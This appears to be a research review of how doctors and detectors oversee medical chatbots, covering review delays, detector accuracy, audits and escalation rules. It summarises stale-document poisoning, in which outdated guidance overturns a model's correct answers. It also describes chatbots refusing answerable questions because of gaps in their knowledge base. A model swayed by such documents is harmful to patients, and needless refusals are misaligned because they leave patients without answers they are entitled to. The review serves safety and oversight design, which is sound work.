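Seven overseers filled in a questionnaire about mental load and gave interviews afterwards. They found editing demanding, partly because the same text had to serve the patient, other clinicians and the billing department. g-AMIE's long notes made editing harder, and overseers wanted the symptoms section, often one large paragraph, in bullet points. They still preferred overseeing g-AMIE to overseeing the people, and rated the experience as fair or better in 80% of cases. The researchers did not measure how tiring it would be for overseers to see the patients themselves, so it is unknown whether oversight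 reduces a doctor's mental load.

Overseers were also frustrated that they could only send the message or request a follow-up. They wanted to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. ASHABot's supervisors had likewise been unable to ask for missing details.

### The price of holding advice back

CataractBot's patients could act on an answer before an expert had checked it. g-AMIE's patients get no advice until a doctor has approved it, as long as the chatbot obeys its ban on giving advice. The drafts in hospital inboxes also need a doctor's approval before patients see them.

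The patient has to wait for the doctor's advice. Vedadi and colleagues did not study how long patients would wait, because the overseers had signed up to review cases. Every case still needs a doctor's time, although Vedadi and colleagues argue that their design removes the bottleneck of clinician availability. The design does mean that the doctor and patient no longer have to be free at the same time.

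Suppose patients finish four interviews an hour, day and night, and one doctor reviews ten an hour from 8 am to 6 pm. At 8 am, 56 patients are waiting, and the first has already waited about 14 hours. If the doctor takes them in order, the last waits more than five hours. The doctor has enough time each day to review every case, but if the doctor is ill, nobody gets an answer.

A long wait is dangerous in an emergency. The woman with the ulcer said her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of stomach bleeding. Telling her to go to hospital immediately would count as individual advice under the paper's definition, and Vedadi and colleagues describe no exception for emergencies. A real service would need one, such as a fixed warning for certain symptoms or an urgent queue like the one at PROMPTS. Patients with less serious problems may ask another chatbot while they wait,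 and nobody would review its answer.

A service can shorten the wait by having doctors review the chat as it happens. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan Health, which excludes high-risk conversations. A doctor has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit them or take over, so doctors must be on duty whenever patients are chatting. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations, warns that reviewing every message can tire reviewers and lead to errors. With g-AMIE, the doctor makes one decision per consultation, which is easier to fit into a working day.

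### One hundred real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients who chatted with a newer version of AMIE in 2025, up to five days before an urgent appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. This version did not have g-AMIE's ban on advice. At the end of the chat, it gave patients possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor.

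The safeguard was a doctor who watched the whole chat live through screen sharing. Seven doctors shared this job. They had to stop the chat if the patient asked to stop, or if they saw an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm. Afterwards they spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

The supervisors never had to stop a chat. They made remarks to three patients: one to rule out a possible emergency, one to explain when to seek emergency care, and one to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors in the published version corrected or added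 to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. By either count, supervisors thought most chats needed no correction. But two of the three remarks in the earlier version concerned emergencies, where an omission can do the most damage.

None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is a good result, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also relatively low-risk, because clinic staff had already filtered out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. Nobody needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognize a patient who did. The supervisors described their role as mostly observing, and the study did not test how many errors they would notice.

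AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases that the researchers could follow up, but in 43 cases it was not the first one listed. A patient who reads a wrong diagnosis may worry for days or feel falsely reassured, which is a reason to keep the list from patients until a doctor has seen it, as g-AMIE does.

Live supervision also takes too much staff time for routine use. Each patient needed a doctor or nurse practitioner for the appointment and a separate doctor to watch the chat. Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement resource-intensive and present it as a gold standard for safety research. The arrangement also required a laptop or desktop computer, and many patients needed help with the setup.

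The clinicians who then saw the patients were supposed to read the transcript beforehand. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to, in part because research staff had to email the transcripts. In 33 of the other 44, they rated the chat helpful for preparing for the visit. If a doctor doesn't review a g-AMIE case, the patient gets no answer, which is frustrating but usually safer than getting an unchecked one.

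Google has since extended AMIE to live video consultations, but only in simulations (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*). *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that AMIE's plans over several simulated visits were no worse than those of primary care doctors. No published study appears to have used real patients to test g-AMIE's arrangement, in which patients get no advice until a doctor approves it.

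## Ways to reduce the errors that reach patients

Holding every answer until a doctor approves it, as g-AMIE does, makes every patient wait and still relies on the doctor to notice the faults. A service can also reduce the errors that reach patients, *e*(1 − *r* · *d*), by making fewer errors (lowering *e*), sending the riskiest answers to the expert in time (raising *r*), and helping the expert notice more faults (raising *d*).

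### Answering only from approved documents

The best-tested way to reduce false statements is to confine the chatbot to approved documents and let it decline when those documents don't contain the answer. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) asked several chatbots 62 questions in Japanese about cancer. One version could answer only from the website of Japan's National Cancer Center, another could use only Google results, and a third had no sources. The website covered the subject of exactly half the questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect information or unsupported claims that could cause medical harm.

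| GPT-4 answered from | Questions answered, out of 62 | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer centre's website | 22 | 0 |
| Google results | 30 | 8 |
| No sources | 62 | about 24 |

The quality of the source mattered a great deal. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, the Google version named turkey tail, though there is no good evidence that it works against cancer. Nishisako and colleagues report that this version hallucinated on 6% of questions about subjects the website covered and 19% of the others, but those totals include questions it declined to answer. Of the answers it gave, 27% contained a hallucination.

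With only 22 answers, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. GPT-4 is also an old model. A current one would probably do much better without sources, so confining it to them would help less.

However, the safest chatbot left 40 of the 62 questions unanswered, including nine that the website did cover. A refusal protects patients only if they then ask someone reliable, and CataractBot's patients often searched the internet instead.

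Some refusals are easy to prevent. Sachdeva and colleagues traced 37.5% of CataractBot's "I don't know" responses to gaps in the knowledge base, such as a missing entry on light yoga after surgery. Another 29.4% concerned the patient's own case, and 22.4% followed unclear or incomplete questions. The hospital could fill the gaps in the knowledge base. To handle unclear questions, the chatbot would have to ask what the patient meant, which CataractBot could not do. When a doctor asked a patient to clarify, the chatbot answered the patient's reply with another "I don't know."

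Confining the model to a set of documents can't catch errors in those documents. It may make such errors more harmful, because the model has instructions to rely on the documents over what it learned in training.

### Removing advice that has expired

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how outdated documents affect a model that otherwise answers correctly. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had been reversed, 87 of them in medicine. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own. When the researchers gave it a single outdated document, it got 74 of those wrong.

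Outdated documents mislead a chatbot more often when it is instructed to follow them. Adding such an instruction raised the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned from 30% to 66% for a Llama model and from 37% to 75% for a Qwen model. Most chatbots with a knowledge base rely on such an instruction.

Printing dates on the documents helped little, but stating when the old advice stopped applying worked far better. In 50 cases where Ahmed and colleagues did this, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer every time and the largest Llama model at least 47 times. Smaller models improved less.

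It therefore seems safer to have software drop an entry from the search on its expiry date, unless a named person has renewed it, than to leave the decision to the model. *Toward Vibe Medicine* (2026) proposes something similar for a system that supports doctors' decisions: refreshing guidelines every six months and marking replaced entries as deprecated. No health chatbot service appears to have published a test of expiry dates.

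The main weakness is that nobody knows in advance when guidance will change. If staff recheck each entry every six months, an outdated one will stay in use for three months on average. Urgent changes, such as the withdrawal of a medicine, need a separate alert. *SentryLine* (2026) describes a system for cancer guidelines that detects replaced recommendations and alerts the user to the change. Existing tools that treat each guideline as fixed can't do this.

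Rechecking approved entries takes a small service little time. CataractBot's senior surgeon approved 205 new entries in 24 weeks. At one minute per check, rechecking them all twice a year would take just under seven hours annually. Reviewing the underlying research takes much longer, though AI can do part of it. *GUIDE* (2026) tested a system for updating guidelines, using 12 sets of evidence about eye disease. Each set took 162 minutes, including about 46 minutes of human work, and the system's recommendations agreed with the official ones 92% of the time.

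### Reusing answers that an expert has checked

Many patients ask the same questions, so a service can store verified answers and reuse them. According to Ho and Jain, CataractBot now does this and asks the patient whether the earlier answer helps. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest sending verified information before patients ask. This would be useful the day before surgery, when patients asked 38% of their logistical questions.

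Reusing reviewed answers saves reviewers' time but also repeats their mistakes. An answer that will reach 50 patients should have a second reviewer, since an extra minute of checking adds only about a second per patient. A reused answer may also be wrong for a particular patient. For example, a patient with diabetes may accept fasting advice that a surgeon wrote for someone without diabetes. Each answer should state which patients it applies to, and the chatbot should ask about anything that would change the answer.

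A model can compare each new entry with the existing ones and flag apparent contradictions, such as CataractBot's conflicting advice on hair washing. A person then decides which entry to keep. Sachdeva and colleagues also suggest standard answers with blanks, so that each surgeon can fill in the number of days. These are proposals, and neither would reveal an error that all the entries share.

Two conflicting entries in a knowledge base can both be correct if they come from different countries. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that diagnostic thresholds and approved medicines vary by country, and that models trained mostly on American text may default to American practice. A knowledge base built from international documents needs a rule for which country's guidance takes priority.

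### Checking the draft with a second model

A second model can check a draft within seconds, before either the patient or the expert sees it. The usual method has three steps:

1. A model splits the answer into single claims, such as "adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours".
2. A search program looks for relevant passages in medical literature.
3. A second model compares the claim with the passages and labels it as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or ambiguous.

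*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval-based checking on MedExpert, the set of 540 answers in which specialists had marked the errors. The main test used GPT-5.4 and a library of 30 million passages. The method found 17% of the marked errors when only the label "refuted" counted as detecting an error, and 45% when every label except "supported" counted. On a smaller set of claims that five clinicians had double-checked, the figures were 26% and 56%.

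GPT-5.4 found no more errors when it was allowed to reason for longer, although this used eight times as many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge). An older and smaller model, Mistral Small 3, found more of the errors in the double-checked set (35%, compared with 26% for GPT-5.4), but Huang and colleagues attribute this mostly to lucky guesses. Searching the web instead of the fixed library reduced the share of errors that GPT-5.4 found from 26% to about 15–17%. The search was a large part of the problem, since only 14.5% of the passages from the best search program were fully suitable as evidence. Even a relevant passage can be hard to use, for example if it gives the dose of ibuprofen per kilogram of body weight and the model has to convert it.

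A simpler detector did much better in a different test. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked GPT-5, without the three-step procedure, to find errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical experts and professional fact checkers then judged the disputed passages. GPT-5 had found 71% of the errors that the medical experts confirmed and 80% of those that the fact checkers confirmed. Individual human readers, a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers, had found about 20%.

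These figures overstate GPT-5's performance, because its own alarms helped determine which passages the experts checked. Errors that both GPT-5 and the human readers missed were usually not counted. New runs of the same detector, whose alarms nobody had judged, scored lower but still far above a single human reader.

Cecil and Freedman also found that MedExpert's annotations are incomplete. They showed medical experts a sample of passages that GPT-5 had flagged as wrong but the original specialists had not marked. The experts agreed that 78% of them were wrong. Some of these errors were trivial, but one concerned how much vaginal bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus. Many of the "false alarms" in the MedExpert tests are therefore probably real errors. The incomplete annotations don't explain why the detector missed errors that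 the specialists had marked.

### Several models instead of one

Several models can be used together to check answers for different kinds of risk. In *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the medical, ethical and legal risk of each answer. Three more copies of GPT-4o, given specialist roles and Japanese reference documents, then rated the answer again, and a final copy resolved the disagreements.

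The team tested two versions on 126 answers. Their published scores imply that 51 of these contained medical errors.

| | Faulty answers missed | Sound answers flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4 of 51 | 37 of 75 | 41 |
| Without specialist roles or documents | 11 of 51 | 30 of 75 | 41 |

The specialist roles and documents made the system flag more answers without making it more accurate overall. The extra flags may still be worthwhile, since a missed error can hurt a patient and a false alarm takes a minute of an expert's time. But the full system flagged 84 of the 126 answers, or two thirds, so the experts would still have most of their work to do. The results come from a single old model, and Tamayo and colleagues warn that the scores may change between runs.

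### Detectors are worst at finding omissions

Omissions make up most of the severe errors in current models, and detectors have done little better than chance at finding them. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could tell when an answer left out information that a patient needs for safety. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a complete answer a better score than an incomplete one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The models scored 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench.

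Clinicians would still have had to review 90–92% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. With one set of instructions, GPT-5 Mini caught every incomplete answer in MedExpert, but only because it flagged almost every answer.

Even when a model and a clinician both flagged an answer as incomplete, their reasons fully matched only a quarter of the time. In one case about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician noted that the answer lacked a warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The model instead flagged missing general safety advice and the lack of any mention of pre-eclampsia. A reviewer who relied on the model's flag might have added the wrong warning.

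The strongest model in this test was GPT-5 Mini from 2025, so the largest current models may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a service should not let an answer skip review just because a detector found nothing wrong. Fixed checklists may be more reliable for common subjects. If clinicians decide that every answer about bladder infections must mention fever and back pain, checking for those two items is much easier than noticing without a list that something is missing.

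### Spending a limited number of reviews well

Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them faulty, and its experts have time to review 100. If they choose at random, they will see about five of the faulty answers. If software chooses the 100 instead, they might see 35. These numbers are only illustrative.

| | Random selection | Selection by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers that experts see | 5 | 35 |
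| Corrected if experts notice one third | about 2 | about 12 |
| Corrected if experts notice two thirds | about 3 | about 23 |
| Faulty answers left, in the better case | about 47 | about 27 |

If experts catch a third of the errors, reviewing all 1,000 answers would correct about 17. Reviewing a well-chosen 100 would correct 70% as many. The experts could also spend two minutes on each answer instead of one and finish in 3 hours 20 minutes, compared with almost 17 hours for all 1,000 at one minute each.

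The assumption that software can put 35 of the 50 faulty answers in the queue is weak. If the full multi-agent system performed as it did in its test, it would flag about 46 faulty answers and 470 sound ones. Experts who reviewed 100 of those at random would see only about nine faulty answers.

The GPT-5 detector looks more promising. It wrongly flagged about 6% of sound passages, based on Cecil and Freedman's counts. If each answer were a single passage, it would flag about 36 faulty answers and 57 sound ones, almost exactly what the illustration assumes. But the answers in their data averaged about four passages with factual claims, and each passage could trigger a false alarm. With answers of that length, 100 reviews would cover about 15 faulty ones. Short answers are therefore easier to screen as well as quicker to review.

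### Selecting by harm as well as uncertainty

The expected harm from an error depends on its severity as well as its likelihood. Suppose a chatbot has a 20% chance of giving a wrong phone number and a 2% chance of giving wrong advice on when to stop a blood thinner before surgery. If the second error is 100 times as harmful, its expected harm is ten times as large (2% × 100 = 2, compared with 20% × 1 = 0.2). A system that selected answers for review by uncertainty alone would send the expert the phone number first.

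PROMPTS already sorts mothers' questions by a risk score of this kind. A service can do the same for answers, with clinicians deciding how harmful an error on each subject would be. Huang and colleagues recommend sending cases with low confidence and high stakes to experts. This would miss answers that are confident but wrong, so answers about the most dangerous subjects should go to an expert however confident the model is. A service could test such a system on *MedVAL-Bench*, which contains 840 texts written by language models, with risk grades from 12 physicians.

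The service should hold high-risk answers until an expert approves them. Answers about doses, stopping a medicine, pregnancy, and fasting with diabetes are sensible candidates. All other answers would go out immediately. This limits the delay to the patients whom a wrong answer could harm most, but no published trial seems to have compared it with holding all answers or none. The service also has to recognize the subject correctly. It could mistake a garbled question about a blood thinner for one about diet and send the answer without review.

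Reviewers should still check a few answers chosen at random. Using ten of the 100 reviews this way would mean seeing three or four fewer faulty answers, but without a random sample reviewers could not find out what the selection misses.

### Helping the reviewer notice more

Much less evidence exists on how to make reviewers better at finding errors. Several sensible measures are in use, but nobody has compared services with and without them.

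| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Paid, scheduled time | In use at PROMPTS; no comparison with unpaid review |
| A backup expert | In use at CataractBot; no comparison |
| Feedback on verdicts | ASHABot's supervisors asked for it; untested |
| Sources beside each claim | An experiment with doctors, in which sources also misled them |
| Comments from a second model | Experts changed their verdicts after reading comments; effect on accuracy unknown |
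| Inserted errors | Borrowed from airport security; no published test in a chatbot service |

The first step is to pay reviewers for their time, because ASHABot's unpaid supervisors had little reason to answer. Paying for each answer would reward speed, so a service should probably pay by the hour and set the number of reviews per hour low enough for reviewers to look things up. In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical experts said in 12% of their judgements that they needed to do more research first.

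Showing the source beside each claim would shorten that research, especially for doses and thresholds. But a source that only looks relevant can make a wrong answer more convincing, as Chanda and colleagues found with skin disease. The screen should therefore show the exact sentence that supports the claim and the document's date, and mark claims for which the software found no support. None of this helps with omissions, because there is no claim to put a source beside.

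Comments from a second model can also mislead expert reviewers. After reading comments from GPT-5 and the human readers, some medical experts decided that a passage was wrong although they had seen no error at first. This is useful if the comment is right, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling comment can be wrong. They had the experts judge each passage first, then read the comments, then revise their judgement. A chatbot service could follow the same order for its high-risk answers, though this would slow the review.

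The question put to reviewers may matter too. CataractBot asks them only whether the whole answer is "accurate and complete". Readers in Cecil and Freedman's study also rated whole answers, and their most common rating for short answers with an error in every passage was fully accurate. It may be better to have reviewers tick off each claim and then write down anything missing. Clinicians would find this tedious, which is another reason to give them fewer answers to review.

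### Inserting known errors

Airport scanners add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A chatbot service could test its reviewers the same way by altering a dose or deleting a warning in a few drafts. It could then measure how often reviewers catch errors, which CataractBot's acceptance figures could not measure.

The altered text must never reach a patient. If patients see answers before review, the reviewer can get an altered copy while the patient gets the original. If review comes first, the software must block the altered draft even if the reviewer approves it, then send the reviewer the original to check. This delays the answer, so drafts answering urgent questions should not be altered.

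A reviewer who catches 7 of 20 inserted errors has a measured detection rate of 35%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 59%. Twenty errors are too few to rank individual reviewers. Pooling five reviewers' results would narrow the interval to roughly 26–45%, which is enough to show that a service is missing most of its errors.

The service should tell reviewers immediately when they miss an inserted error, which would also give them the feedback that ASHABot's supervisors wanted. Reviewers should know about the tests in advance, and managers shouldn't use the results to punish anyone. Otherwise reviewers may reject sound answers to be safe, so the service should also count wrong rejections. The method measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that are inserted, and they may learn to recognize the inserted errors.

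### Auditing answers after patients receive them

In an audit, independent clinicians check a random sample of the answers patients received. The most important measure is the share of these answers that are faulty despite all the other safeguards. PROMPTS audits its answers but has not published the results.

The audit sample has to be fairly large, because even if auditors check 300 answers and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 1%. Checking 300 answers at two minutes each takes ten hours, which seems reasonable for a service that gives 10,000 answers a year.

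One auditor per answer is not enough. Judging by the readers in Cecil and Freedman's study, a single auditor may miss most of the errors, which would make the service look much safer than it is. Two clinicians should read each answer separately, a detector's comments should be added afterwards, and a third clinician should settle disagreements. A service that can't do this for 300 answers would learn more from auditing 100 this way.

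An audit comes too late for some patients in the sample but can still help others. When auditors find a dangerous answer, staff should contact the patient, correct the knowledge base and search the records for everyone else who received the same advice. The search is easy if the service records which knowledge base entry each answer came from.

### When no expert replies

Every service needs a rule for the questions that no expert gets to. Even with CataractBot's backup doctor and reminders, some patients waited for corrections that never came. The rule should depend on what could go wrong if the patient acts on a bad answer, or on none. No trial has tested a complete set of rules, but the cases suggest the following:

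1. If the message mentions a danger sign, such as heavy bleeding, the patient immediately gets a fixed, approved instruction to seek urgent care. This should not wait for an expert.
2. If the answer is high-risk, the service holds it and tells the patient when to expect a reply and whom to phone in the meantime. If the first expert doesn't respond, the question goes to a backup who is on duty.
3. If the backup doesn't respond either, the service tells the patient that nobody has been able to answer and gives a number where somebody will. It never releases the draft just because time has run out.
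4. If the answer is low-risk, the patient gets it at once with a label that nobody has checked it. If no verdict arrives by the deadline, the patient gets a message saying so.
5. If an expert rejects an answer but sends no correction, the service withdraws the answer, asks the backup to correct it and gives the patient a contact.

The deadline should depend on when the patient has to act. A patient who asks at 10 pm about eating breakfast before surgery needs an answer before breakfast, even if three hours is normally soon enough. If two experts each have an 80% chance of replying in time and their absences are unrelated, at least one will reply in time 96% of the time. The chance is lower for two surgeons who operate on the same mornings, so they are poor backups for each other.

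Labels on unchecked answers can help a little. The review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* describes an experiment in which people noticed more of a chatbot's false statements when it used polite, cautious language. In another experiment, warning people about possible errors made them less likely to accept misinformation, especially people who enjoy thinking hard. Patients who are frightened or in pain may not read so carefully, so a label is not enough for a high-risk answer.

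A service should also decide in advance what to do when unanswered questions pile up. It can call in more staff, stop enrolling patients or limit the chatbot to subjects for which it has verified answers. Letting the model answer more questions itself, as Jacaranda did, is reasonable only if an audit has shown that it answers such questions well enough.
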